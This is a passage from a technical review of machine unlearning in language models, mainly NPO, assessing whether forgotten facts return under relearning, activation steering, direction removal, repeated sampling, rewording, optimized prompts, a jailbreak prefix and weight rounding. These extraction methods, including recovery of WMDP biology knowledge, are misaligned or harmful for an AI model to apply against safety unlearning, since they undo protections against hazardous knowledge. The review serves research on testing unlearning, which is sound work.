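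But the Harry Potter questions are all about one fictional world, so the same few names keep changing, and the differences between the two versions should look alike. The TOFU questions are about many unrelated authors, each with a different name and replacement, so the vectors would probably scatter more even if the model knew every author. The texts also include the answers, so some of what the hidden states contain comes from the text itself. A fairer test would use the same TOFU questions on a model before fine-tuning, when it doesn't know the authors, and after, when it does.

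NPO changed the scatter only slightly. It rose from 0.507 to 0.580 for Harry Potter in Llama-2-7B-chat but fell from 0.379 to 0.333 for William Shakespeare. This could mean that the knowledge remains in place, or that the measure mostly tracks names.

Peleg and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge with activation steering. For each question, they computed a difference vector of the same kind and added it to the model's hidden state near the end of the network, as the model began its answer. They sampled many short answers with and without this vector and counted how often words from the right answer appeared. The steering score is the chance that a random steered result is higher than a random unsteered one, so 0.5 means steering makes no difference. The table gives each score for the original model and then for the NPO model. ROUGE-L is a version of ROUGE, computed here on the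 forget set.

| Model | Concept | ROUGE-L | Steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Harry Potter | 0.131 → 0.127 | 0.43 → 0.76 |
| Llama-2-7B | Star Wars | 0.152 → 0.108 | 0.45 → 0.67 |
| Llama-2-7B | Shakespeare | 0.090 → 0.092 | 0.50 → 0.80 |
| Llama-3-8B | Harry Potter | 0.062 → 0.112 | 0.42 → 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B | Star Wars | 0.113 → 0.167 | 0.42 → 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | Shakespeare | 0.068 → 0.096 | 0.43 → 0.78 |
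| Qwen2.5-7B | Harry Potter | 0.106 → 0.198 | 0.43 → 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Star Wars | 0.098 → 0.189 | 0.48 → 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Shakespeare | 0.080 → 0.105 | 0.50 → 0.71 |

Steering helped all nine NPO models but helped the original models little or not at all. This is only weak evidence that NPO suppressed answers that steering could bring back, because the ROUGE-L scores show little sign of unlearning. Peleg and colleagues count a run as successful unlearning only if ROUGE-L is below 0.10 and the model keeps at least 80% of its retain-set score. Only two of the nine NPO runs qualified, both for Shakespeare, and in both the original model was already below 0.10. ROUGE-L went up in seven of the nine runs.

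A sign error in training may explain this. The NPO loss that Peleg and colleagues print has the exponent $-\beta$ where the original has $\beta$, and minimizing it would make the forget-set answers more probable. The sign could be a misprint, but another of their results also points to reversed training. They measured how often a forget-set answer was less probable than a retain-set answer. After NPO with KLR, which should hold the retain set steady, this happened between 16% and 48% of the time, compared with at least 83% in the original models. The forget-set answers had therefore become more probable relative to the retain-set answers, the opposite of what NPO should do.

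If the training did run in reverse, the steering scores are not evidence about NPO. Even if it didn't, the scores come from models that had mostly not forgotten the concepts. The best case is a run with KLR on Llama-2-7B, where ROUGE-L for Harry Potter fell from 0.131 to 0.098 and the steering score was 0.77. This is one marginal success, and it lacks a control model that was never trained on the novels.

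The link between geometry and recovery is also uncertain. Across 44 or 45 unlearned models from five methods, the distance measure above had a correlation of 0.00 with steering success. Another measure of scatter had a correlation of 0.48, so more scattered models tended to be easier to steer toward the answer. If scatter indicated that knowledge was gone, these models should have been harder to steer.

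### Removing a single direction

The clearest sign that an NPO model retains knowledge is that removing one direction from its hidden states restores much of its lost accuracy. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong post, reports this result for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP's biology questions. NPO lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 26.6%, close to guessing. Removing the direction raised it to 56.4%, recovering 64% of the lost accuracy. For RMU, the same kind of change raised accuracy from 28.0% to 53.9%.

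Unlike a trained probe, this change can't have supplied the answers itself, because it removes the same direction for every question, and one direction can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions. The post reports the best recovery for each method, which may make the figures slightly too high, but picking the best of several attempts can't plausibly explain a 30-point rise on a test of this size.

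The post warns that the NPO result is hard to interpret because the model's output was incoherent. NPO may have damaged the model's ability to handle multiple-choice questions, and removing the direction may have restored it. But even with that ability restored, scoring 56.4% requires some knowledge of biology, and removing the direction added none, so the knowledge was still in the weights after NPO. As in the relearning tests on WMDP, there is no control model, so we can't say how much of the recovered knowledge was specifically hazardous.

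## Do other wordings or repeated questions draw the answers out?

Most people who use a language model can only ask it questions, not retrain it or read its hidden states, but they can ask as often as they like and in any words. If NPO has removed a fact, repeating or rewording the question should not produce it more often than the retrained model does by chance.

### Asking the same question many times

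Benchmarks usually take the model's most probable token at each step, so the model gives the same answer on every run. Chatbots usually sample, picking tokens at random according to their probabilities, so their answers vary. A benchmark that scores only the top answer doesn't show whether the probability of the right answer has fallen to 2% or to zero.

Someone who asks repeatedly can. If the model gives the right answer 2% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in 64 tries is

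$$1-0.98^{64}\approx 0.73.$$

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this into a score. Leak@k is the expected score of the best answer among $k$ samples, where "best" means closest to the forgotten fact. They generate 200 answers to each question. If $c$ of these are correct, the estimated chance that a random selection of $k$ includes at least one correct answer is

$$1-\binom{200-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{200}{k},$$

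and they average this over all questions.

They tested NPO on the 10% TOFU task with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A language model scored the answers by entailment, so correct answers in different wording also counted. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly at least once. The last row gives the NPO model's lead over the retrained model as a share of the original model's lead over the retrained model.

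| Model | Top answer only | 1 sample | 8 samples | 64 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3 | 28.8 | 63.5 | 84.4 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 20.6 | 47.6 | 69.2 | 74.5 |
| Retrained | 8.3 | 16.9 | 38.0 | 56.5 | 62.2 |
| NPO's share of the lead | 41% | 31% | 38% | 46% | 47% |

The NPO model rose from 19.0 to 69.2, and the retrained model, which never saw these authors, rose almost as much, from 8.3 to 56.5. Most of the NPO model's rise is therefore what lucky guessing would produce anyway, so it gives little support to Reisizadeh and colleagues' description of current methods as giving only an illusion of forgetting.

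The remaining lead of about 13 points at 64 samples is good evidence of leftover knowledge. General damage can't explain it, because the NPO model scored as well as the original on the authors it was supposed to keep. However, the top answers alone had already shown a lead of about 11 points, so in this experiment the ordinary benchmark setting would have revealed the incomplete forgetting if someone had compared the result with the retrained model.

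Sampling changed the NPO model's accuracy on individual questions but hardly changed its average, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled. The model's top answer was wrong on 81% of the questions, and on these about 11% of its sampled answers were right. On the other 19%, where its top answer was right, only 62% of its sampled answers were.

### Why more tries can make the test worse

Suppose the NPO model gives an answer 2% of the time and the retrained model guesses it 1% of the time. After 64 tries, the chance of having seen the answer at least once is 73% for the NPO model and 47% for the retrained model. After 500 tries, both chances are above 99%, and the test no longer distinguishes the models. Repeated tries are more informative when the fact is almost impossible to guess. If the retrained model would produce *Le Petit Sultan* once in a million tries, then seeing it in 64 answers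 from the NPO model is strong evidence that the title is still stored.

The results on MUSE News are hard to interpret because a long, rambling output can get full marks. The score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's best attempt, and the correct answers are only a few keywords long. In their 2026 paper on hidden states, Reisizadeh and colleagues report scores at 64 samples of 90.9 for NPO and 92.0 for SimNPO, against 96.4 for the original model.

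These results don't include a score for the retrained model, but examples in the 2025 paper suggest that it would also score well. One question was which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. The retrained model's top answer was a string of codes, but one of its 64 samples gave the correct number, 669. It also correctly gave the number of job cuts at Vodafone (11,000) and the amount of data that hackers stole from a Russian weapons maker (100 gigabytes). Some of these facts may also appear in the news articles that the retrained model was trained on. Whatever the reason, a score of 90.9 doesn't mean that 94% of the original model's knowledge remains.

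On TOFU, the 2026 paper reports 75.9 for NPO and 84.3 for the original model, again without a retrained model for comparison. The 2025 experiment's retrained score of 56.5 is a reasonable stand-in, because that experiment used the same base model and sampling settings, and its original model scored almost the same. By that measure, the newer NPO model kept about 70% of the original's lead over the retrained model, compared with 46% for the earlier one. However, RMU scored 96.7 in the same table, well above the original model. Unlearning can't have taught the model new facts about these authors, so some of that score must come from lucky guesses or from wrong answers that the judge accepted. Each extra sample gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong answer.

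### How a suppressed answer gets out

The results depend heavily on whether sampling allows improbable tokens. The top-p setting limits sampling to the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability. When Reisizadeh and colleagues set this total to 20%, the score on TOFU hardly rose with more tries, but when they allowed all tokens, it rose with every doubling of the number of tries. A developer who controls the sampling settings can therefore make leaks much rarer without changing what the model stores, but this doesn't help once the weights are public.

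TOFU includes a question about the name of an author born in Tel Aviv on 25 May 1930, and the correct answer is Moshe Ben-David. With sampling limited to the most probable tokens, the closest of the NPO model's 128 answers was "Amos Golan", the same wrong name that the retrained model gave. With all tokens allowed, the NPO model produced "Moshe Ben-David", while the retrained model's closest answer was still "Amos Golan". This result is expected if NPO suppressed the name rather than removing it, but it is a single chosen example, and the name could be guessed. A model unlearned with another method produced "Yossi Ben-David".

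An unlearned model may leak an answer after sampling just one unlikely token. When asked the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, the unlearned model gave the first digit of "£45.50" a probability of 18%. By the last digit, the probability had risen to 86%. This fits the uneven case described earlier for the NPO loss, in which training makes the start of a fact improbable and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. But the figures are averages over only two leaked answers, and Llama 2 may have learned the fee in its original training. A model that has never seen the price can also complete its last digits easily.

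### Reworded questions and other formats

NPO trains on particular questions, so a model might learn to avoid the answer only when a question uses the same wording. Lu and colleagues tested this by rewording the 400 TOFU questions that their models had unlearned. The table gives the ROUGE scores.

| Model | Trained wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.908 | 0.522 |
| Retrained | 0.381 | 0.348 |
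| NPO | 0.286 | 0.230 |

The new wording did not draw out the answers. The NPO model did worse on it than on the trained wording, and worse than the retrained model on both. Taken at face value, these results mean that the forgetting carried over completely to the new wording.

There are two reasons to doubt this. The NPO model was badly damaged, as its relearning results also showed, and a model that often produces gibberish will do badly on any wording. The reworded questions were also hard for the original model, before any unlearning. Its lead over the retrained model shrank from 53 points to 17, so the reworded questions would have been unlikely to reveal the knowledge even if the NPO model had kept all of it.

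Another experiment by Lu and colleagues suggests that NPO's effect can spread too far. They added 400 paraphrased copies of the forget-set examples to the retain set. A model retrained on that set learned many of the facts from the paraphrases and scored 0.559 on the forget set. The NPO model scored 0.329, so it had lost answers that it was supposed to keep in paraphrased form. Its score on the retain set was again very low (0.320, against 0.905 for the retrained model), so it is hard to tell whether the forgetting carried over to paraphrases or the model lost ability in general.

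Forgetting carries over much less well from a passage to questions about it. The MUSE News model trained with NPO and GDR no longer recited the articles when given their openings, but when asked ordinary questions about their content, it kept about 70% of the original model's lead over the retrained model.

In the RWKU results from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, adversarial questions were no better than ordinary ones at drawing out answers. The NPO model kept 41% of the original model's score on adversarial questions, 47% on ordinary questions and 54% on fill-in-the-blank questions.

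NPO can suppress an answer across different phrasings of a question, but most of the evidence comes from a damaged model. When the model still worked well and the format changed from reciting text to answering questions, most of the knowledge was still available.

### Optimized prompts and examples in the prompt

Researchers also use programs to search for prompts that draw out forgotten answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues optimized a prompt on some forget-set questions and tested it on others, which is sensible because a prompt tuned to one answer may supply that answer itself. On TOFU, the NPO model's ROUGE was 0.219, the SimNPO model's was 0.237 and the original model's was 0.306. On MUSE News, the scores were 0.113, 0.109 and 0.175, in the same order.

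This attack drew less out of the NPO model than out of the original model, but it may be too weak to draw much out of either. The original model scored only 0.306 on TOFU even though it contains the answers. The retrained model in the rewording test scored higher without containing them, though it was a larger model. The attack's failure on the NPO model is therefore little evidence that NPO removed the answers.

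Peleg and colleagues report the opposite result. Their optimized prompts got the right answer to every test question from seven of nine NPO models, but to none from the original models. The zeros are more likely to be placeholders for attacks that were never run, since NPO can't have made the facts easier to reach. Each run also used only five questions, chosen for their short answers, which are the easiest for an optimized prompt to force out of a model that doesn't know them. They also state in their summary that the attack scored zero on Llama-3 under every unlearning method, but their full results show it succeeding on all five questions for each Llama-3 model trained with NPO. These scores shouldn't count as evidence either way.

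A gentler method, putting five example questions and answers in the prompt before the real question, recovered almost nothing. Across the nine NPO models, accuracy changed by between −0.04 and +0.08. All the changes are multiples of 0.04, so each run probably had about 25 questions, and the largest gain would be two extra correct answers.

This result is weak evidence that NPO removed the concepts, because the examples barely helped the original models either, with gains between 0 and 0.12. Most of these NPO models had not forgotten the concepts, as the steering results also suggested. Examples in the prompt mostly show a model what kind of answer to give, so a model that already gives that kind of answer gains little from them, whether or not it still stores the fact.

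### When no answer comes out

When repeated questions fail to draw out an answer, we can put an upper limit on how often ordinary users will see it. If 200 samples contain no correct answer, we can be about 95% confident that the model gives it less than 1.5% of the time. This limit is useful to a company that worries about its chatbot reciting someone's address, but it holds only for the wording and sampling settings tested. It also doesn't rule out a rate of 0.1%, at which the model would almost certainly produce the address within 10,000 tries.

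Failing to draw out answers is much weaker evidence about what the weights contain, as the WMDP results show. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled answers to the WMDP biology questions from Zephyr-7B after NPO and recovered nothing. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 26% however many times they asked. When they removed the options and sampled open-ended answers, their judge found no hazardous knowledge in them.

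The constant 26% is a sign of something other than ignorance. A model that guessed afresh each time would pick the right option at least once in 64 tries on almost every question, so this model must have made the same choice nearly every time. When the researchers added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94% of the time and the original model 12%. The NPO model's written answers were often gibberish. Reisizadeh and colleagues call this over-forgetting in one place and effective removal of the knowledge in another, but a model that still stored the answers and no longer engaged with the questions would produce the same results.

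The relearning test by Łucki and colleagues gives some reason to think the model does store the answers. They briefly trained a different NPO version of the same base model on general biology, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy.

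## What decides how much comes back?

NPO's loss shrinks as an answer becomes less probable, so training may weaken before the fact is gone. If that were the main reason facts return, GA should leave less behind, because its loss has no lower bound. There are at least three other possible causes: both losses depend only on the model's outputs, researchers train at low learning rates, and retain terms keep the model near its starting point. Most experiments change several of these at once. How the model learned a fact also affects how much returns.

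### Does the missing floor help gradient ascent?

The rounding experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues comes closest to a clean test, because it ran GA and NPO on the same texts with the same choices of retain term. The table gives VerbMem, the recitation score, at full precision and after rounding to 4 bits. At 4 bits, the original model scored 85.3 on Books and 34.2 on News, and the retrained model scored 13.6 and 18.5.

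| Retain term | Books: GA | Books: NPO | News: GA | News: NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 7.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 16.2 |
| GDR | 0.0 → 17.9 | 0.4 → 66.0 | 0.0 → 25.0 | 0.3 → 33.2 |
| KLR | 13.0 → 75.6 | 12.4 → 70.9 | 14.1 → 33.8 | 16.6 → 34.1 |

With KLR, GA and NPO gave nearly the same result, and on Books slightly more text came back after GA. Forgotten text can therefore return even when the loss has no floor.

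With GDR, the choice of loss made a large difference. On Books, the GA model regained only 6% of the original model's lead over the retrained model, while the NPO model regained 73%. GA's updates stay at full strength, and GDR may have limited them less than KLR did, so the GA model's weights probably ended up further from their starting values. But after rounding, the GA model could still answer questions about the novels. Its KnowMem rose from 2.9 to 33.7, slightly above the NPO model's 31.9 and well above the rounded retrained model's 24.1.

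Without a retain term, rounding the weights restored some recitation after NPO and none after GA. This is the most direct comparison of the two losses, and it suggests that NPO's fading loss kept the model closer to its original weights. It is weak evidence about what text the models still stored, because both had collapsed.

### Retraining on a few facts

The methods rank differently when the models are retrained. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, both with 3 billion weights, to unlearn 5% of the celebrity questions in FaithUn (the forget set, about 33 questions). They stopped each unlearning run once accuracy on these questions had fallen to 33%, the level expected from guessing among three options. They then fine-tuned the model on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tested it on the rest. In a separate test, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general dataset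 of instructions and responses. The table gives the highest accuracy each model reached during fine-tuning, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Llama: a tenth | Llama: 30% | Llama: Alpaca | Qwen: a tenth | Qwen: 30% | Qwen: Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 68.4% | 73.3% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 66.7% | 63.6% |
| GA with GDR | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 42.9% | 23.3% |
| RMU | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% | 42.1% | 46.7% | 23.8% |
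| NPO with a retain term | 18.3% | 18.8% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 47.9% | 18.2% |

After fine-tuning on a tenth of the forget set, knowledge targeted by NPO came back least on both models. This suggests that the floor isn't the main cause, since it should have made that knowledge come back most.

NPO's 18.3% may not reflect any recovery. Yang and colleagues retested only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly, so every score starts at zero. A model that knew none of the answers and guessed again among the three options would get a third of them right. It would reach 18.3% by switching just 37% of its answers to another option at random, since half of those switches would be correct. By the same reasoning, most of the Alpaca scores are not evidence of recovery, although GA's 63.6% on Qwen probably is.

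The test is also very small. A tenth of the forget set is two or three questions, which leaves about 20 for testing. GA's 68.4% on Llama is 13 right out of 19, and guessing would do at least that well about once in 500 attempts. RMU's 52.6% is 10 out of 19, and guessing would do at least that well about once in 15 attempts, or more often when researchers report the best of several learning rates. NPO's highest score, 47.9% on Qwen, is about 8 out of 16, where guessing would get about 5 on average.

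This test therefore clearly shows that facts returned after GA, but it doesn't establish that any returned after NPO. It doesn't show that NPO removed the facts either, because training on so few questions may have been too weak to change the model's answers.

Plain GA is also a poor comparison for NPO here because it had no retain term. On Llama, it cut accuracy on other celebrity questions from 89.2% to 58.4%, while NPO cut it only to 77.6%. GA with GDR is the fairer comparison. On Llama, much more knowledge still came back with GA and GDR than with NPO. On Qwen, the gap was 4.5 points, or about one question, after fine-tuning on 10%, and NPO was ahead after 30%.

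The learning rates may have differed too. For each method, Yang and colleagues used the lowest rate they found that still reached the stopping point. NPO's updates shrink during training, so it may have needed a higher rate or more steps than GA. That could have changed the weights more and made the change harder to reverse, which would explain NPO's low scores even if its loss has no particular advantage.

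### Would a loss on hidden states remove more?

GA and NPO train only on output probabilities, while RMU scrambles the hidden states directly. If training on outputs were the main reason knowledge returns, it should return less easily after RMU.

In most tests it returned more easily, as in the WMDP relearning experiment by Łucki and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also used RMU to make the Llama model forget 1% of TOFU, then fine-tuned it on a tenth of those questions. ROUGE on the rest rose from 14.0 to 88.0, close to the original model's 90.4. After GA, the same treatment raised it from 19.5 to only 48.7. (There was no retrained control, and some TOFU answers give hints about others.)

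These comparisons show that changing hidden states is not enough to remove a fact. Output-based losses may still be part of the reason knowledge comes back, because RMU differs from NPO in other ways. RMU targets the hidden states of a chosen layer, the seventh in these FaithUn runs, and later layers may keep whatever they stored. A method that changed the states in every layer might do better.

### Learning rate

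The learning rate has a clearer effect, at least on what returns after rounding. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised it in their Books experiment, VerbMem at 4 bits with KLR was 16.1 for NPO and 16.4 for GA, compared with 70.9 and 75.6 at the usual rate. The higher rate prevented the return for both losses, even with a retain term. However, they also adjusted the weight of the retain term and updated only selected parts of the model, so the learning rate may not account for the whole difference.

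The NPO model could still answer questions about the novels, as in the high-rate run with GDR. Its KnowMem score at 4 bits was 36.9, almost the same as the rounded original model's 36.8.

### Longer and stronger unlearning

The number of training steps also matters, since small changes can add up. Hu and colleagues found that unlearning was harder to reverse in models from later in an unlearning run. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, varied both the learning rate and the amount of unlearning. They call forgetting reversible if brief fine-tuning restores nearly all of the lost accuracy on the forget set, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins performance on the retain set. Of the four possible combinations, developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

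Researchers trained Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, to forget research abstracts and computer code in 100 successive requests, each applied to the model produced by the last. They then fine-tuned it on all the forgotten texts. The table gives accuracy after unlearning and after relearning. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

| Learning rate | GA: forget set | GA: retain set | NPO: forget set | NPO: retain set | NPO with KLR: forget set |
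|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 78.3 → 81.2 | 64.1 → 65.5 | 78.8 → 83.8 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 51.0 → 82.7 | 52.3 → 65.5 | 77.6 → 83.8 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 37.8 → 57.0 | 37.9 → 45.6 | 64.3 → 60.7 |

At the lowest rate, NPO caused almost no forgetting, so there was little to recover. At the middle rate, the model lost 28 points, and relearning restored them all. At the highest rate, the model was still 22 points below the original on the forget set after relearning, but it was also 20 points below on the retain set. The loss was harder to reverse with stronger training, but it was no more selective.

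GA did far more damage than NPO at the middle rate, but relearning still undid all of it. At the highest rate, GA permanently broke the model. The floor in NPO's loss seems to matter here, since it kept NPO from doing as much damage as GA under the same settings.

Relearning used the forgotten texts themselves, with no retrained model as a control, so a full return to 78.9% doesn't prove that knowledge of them had stayed in the weights. At the two lower rates, every relearned model in the table scored higher than the original on the forget set. Xu, Yue and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may strengthen useful features, but the extra training on the test material is a simpler explanation.

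The losses at the highest rate may also not be irreversible, because relearning seems to have done damage of its own, and gentler relearning might have recovered more. The accuracy of NPO with KLR on the texts it was relearning fell from 64.3% to 60.7%. In another run at the same rate, after only six requests, the NPO model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 24.7% before relearning to 2.0% after it.

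The amount of training can determine how much comes back, even when the learning rate is fixed. Xu, Yue and colleagues used NPO at a learning rate of 0.000005 to make Qwen-2.5-7B forget mathematics problems. After six unlearning requests, its GSM8K score had dropped from 80.1% to 71.8%, and relearning raised it to 75.7%. After 100 requests, the score was 0.4%, and relearning left it at zero. However, this is damage to a broad skill, and the result may not apply to single facts.

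RMU did better than NPO in one of their runs. On Yi-6B at the highest rate, relearning brought the RMU model back to 56.8% on the retain set but only 45.5% on the forget set, so the lasting loss was mostly on the forgotten texts. At the middle rate, relearning reversed RMU's forgetting almost completely. RMU acts on hidden states, which may help when training is strong enough, though the doubts about relearning at the highest rate also apply here.

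### Can internal changes predict the return?

Xu, Yue and colleagues also measured how much unlearning had changed the models internally. They compared the main directions of variation in each layer's hidden states, the average position of those states, and the pattern of similarities between inputs. A fourth measure, Fisher information, estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight.

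Their summary score, the mean PCA distance, comes from principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which data vary most. For each layer $i$ of the original model, they find the two main directions and record the average position of the hidden states along them. They do the same for the unlearned model, using the original model's directions, and average the distance between the two positions over all $L$ layers:

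$$D=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left\lVert p_i^{\text{unlearned}}-p_i^{\text{original}}\right\rVert.$$

For GA on Yi-6B, the distance before any relearning was about 10 and 12 at the two lower rates, where the unlearning was reversible, and 133 at the highest, where it was irreversible. Accuracy alone distinguished these cases less well because it was very low in all three.

The measure works less well for comparing different methods. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a GA model at a distance of 2.56 went from 0% to 77.2% on the forget set after relearning. An NPO model trained at a higher rate had a distance of 1.26 but recovered to only 43.6%. If distance alone decided recovery, the NPO model should have recovered at least as much as the GA model. The measure averages over many hidden states and keeps only two directions per layer, so a model could lose or keep a fact without changing the measure much.

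Another of their experiments shows that a failed recovery can be misleading. After 100 requests with GA, Yi-6B had an accuracy of 0% on the forgotten texts. Rounding the weights to 4 bits left it at 0%. Paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak prefix (text meant to get around a model's restrictions) and five examples from the forget set raised it to 0.03% at most. Fine-tuning on the forget set then raised it to 78.2%, almost exactly its original level.

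Xu, Yue and colleagues conclude that the knowledge was inaccessible without changing the weights. They also retrained the model on other data, which helps show how much of the recovery depended on the forgotten texts. Training on as many examples as the forget set contained brought accuracy back to 75.9% with retain-set data and 65.7% with unrelated data. Much of this recovery must have been general language ability, because the model had collapsed on all text and any working language model can predict many of the next words in an abstract or a piece of code. The experiment still shows that rounding and prompts can fail to recover accuracy that brief training restores.

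### Do retain terms protect the forgotten facts?

A retain term can limit how much a model forgets. In the Yi-6B experiment at the middle learning rate, NPO alone lowered forget-set accuracy by 28 points, while NPO with the KLR retain term lowered it by about one. Both runs used the same NPO loss, learning rate and number of requests, so the difference comes from the retain term. Because the two models forgot different amounts, we can't tell from their later scores whether the retain term makes a given amount of forgetting easier to reverse.

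Deeb and Roger tested this with a retraining experiment on GA and RMU. They split the forget set into facts unrelated to each other, retrained the unlearned model on some of them and tested it on the others. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone guess that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980.

They made Llama 3 with 8 billion weights forget facts of four kinds: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and randomly generated birthdays. They unlearned plain sentences, then retrained and tested the model on multiple-choice questions. Each run retrained on 628 facts and tested 157 others. They measured success with a recovery rate,

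$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{unlearned model's accuracy after retraining}}{\text{original model's accuracy after the same retraining}},$$

where both accuracies are on the facts left out of retraining. Giving the original model the same retraining is a useful control, because practice with the question format could improve its score too.

For the three kinds of facts that the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods (GA with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers). Each method was tuned so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. The recovery rate doesn't subtract lucky guesses, but recovery is still very large after doing so. If the original model scored 75%, for example, a rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 66%, which is 82% of the original's lead over the 25% expected from guessing.

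Deeb and Roger then let the methods damage the model's other abilities more, to test whether preserving those abilities had kept the methods from removing the facts. They weakened the retain term in RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Retraining still restored high accuracy on the forgotten years. It often recovered the facts even when unlearning used no retain term. Retain terms can therefore make forgetting shallower, but dropping them doesn't reliably remove what the model knows.

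The experiment that produced the 88% figure did not test NPO. The most similar method it tested was GA with a retain term, and NPO's first steps are GA steps, so a similar result for NPO would not be surprising. But the results from Yang and colleagues give some reason to think that less knowledge could come back after NPO.

### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

The results were different for the birthdays, which the model could not have known from its original training. Deeb and Roger therefore first taught them to the model in a separate fine-tuning stage, much as TOFU does with its fictitious authors. The recovery rate was below 35% after GA or training on wrong answers, but it was still high after RMU.

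A recovery rate below 35% may mean that no knowledge came back. In the control run, a model that had never trained on the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy. If the original model scored close to 100%, the control model's recovery rate would be about 31%.

Failed recoveries are usually weak evidence, but this one is stronger than most because Deeb and Roger showed that their test can find hidden birthdays. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them with GA by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on these birthdays was 35% after unlearning, and retraining on other birthdays quickly raised it to 83%. The same kind of retraining recovered little when GA could change the whole model, which suggests that GA had removed many of the birthdays. However, each fact may still have been hidden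 in a separate place in the ordinary model, where the test could miss it.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which later training can easily undo. They caution that they tried only one dataset of this kind, and the result was sensitive to its details. An earlier version accidentally contained a few names with more than one birthday, and retraining did recover the information with that version.

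How often a model has seen a fact may explain part of the difference. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested this in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, with some people's biographies appearing ten times as often as others'. They then used GA or SimNPO to make the models forget answers to questions about one attribute, such as a person's employer.

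In the smallest model, GA pushed accuracy on the questions below 20% for both groups. But when given the start of a biography to continue, the model still completed the missing attribute about 20 percentage points more often for the frequent people. SimNPO showed a similar pattern. With GA, larger models lost more of the answers but kept more of the biographies, so the gap between answering and completing grew with model size.

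Krishnan and colleagues found the same effect of frequency in OLMo-7B. Its training data is public, so they could count how often the two parts of a fact appeared near each other. They compared common and rare facts about capitals, authors and other subjects. The common facts appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones. When they used SimNPO to make the model forget capitals, it forgot the rare facts faster. For common facts, the model could stop giving the answer but still do almost as well as before on true-or-false questions about it.

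These experiments did not include NPO or any retraining, so they measure how hard a fact is to suppress, not how readily it returns. The result fits Hu and colleagues' relearning experiment with pairs of names, in which frequent pairs came back sooner than rare ones. Many related texts may also leave traces of a famous fact in the model, and unlearning one question about the fact would leave most of those traces intact.

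### What this means for TOFU

TOFU's facts have both properties that seem to make forgetting easier. The model learns them in a short fine-tuning stage and trains on them only a few times (Yang and colleagues, for example, made five passes over the data). If NPO resembles GA in this respect, its results will look better on TOFU than on facts from the original training. Success on TOFU is then weak evidence that NPO can remove hazardous knowledge or a well-known person's details. Failure on TOFU is more serious, because its facts should be comparatively easy to remove.

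MUSE has the same limitation, and WMDP is the only one of the three main benchmarks without it. TOFU is still a fair test for a developer who has fine-tuned a model on customer records and wants to remove some of them.

An experiment could separate these effects by using NPO to make one model forget both kinds of facts, matched for how often the model had seen them, and then retraining it on unrelated facts from each group. None of the experiments described here did this.

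## Can NPO be changed so that it removes more?

Several groups have modified NPO, or replaced its loss, to stop forgotten text from coming back. Each change is based on an idea about why the text returned, so its results also test that idea. Most target one recovery test, so their results on other tests are more informative.

### Making unlearning survive rounding

If text returns at 4 bits because training moved the weights too little, moving them further should prevent it. A higher learning rate does that, but it also damages the whole model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore used a high rate on only part of the model, in a method they call SURE (Saliency-Based Unlearning with a Large Learning Rate). They divide the model into modules, such as attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and give each module $i$ with weights $\theta_i$ a score,

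$$s_i=\left\lVert \nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\right\rVert,$$

computed on the original model. A high score means that a small change to the module would have a large effect on the unlearning loss. They train only the top 1%, 5% or 10% of modules and freeze the rest.

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning* instead builds the rounding into training. For each weight, it estimates how sensitive the losses on the forget set and the retain set are to a change in that weight. It selects the roughly 0.1% of weights with the highest ratio of forget-set to retain-set sensitivity, and rounds the rows that contain them whenever it computes the forgetting loss. This trains the model to keep suppressing the text after rounding. The full method also restricts updates to the layers that matter much more for forgetting than for retained knowledge.

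The table compares the two methods on Books, with every model rounded to 4 bits. The last row uses the simulated rounding without the restriction on layers.

| Model at 4 bits | VerbMem | KnowMem | KnowMem on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 13.6 | 24.1 | 62.0 |
| NPO with GDR | 66.0 | 31.9 | 53.2 |
| NPO with GDR and SURE | 0.0 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| NPO with KLR | 70.9 | 34.2 | 50.4 |
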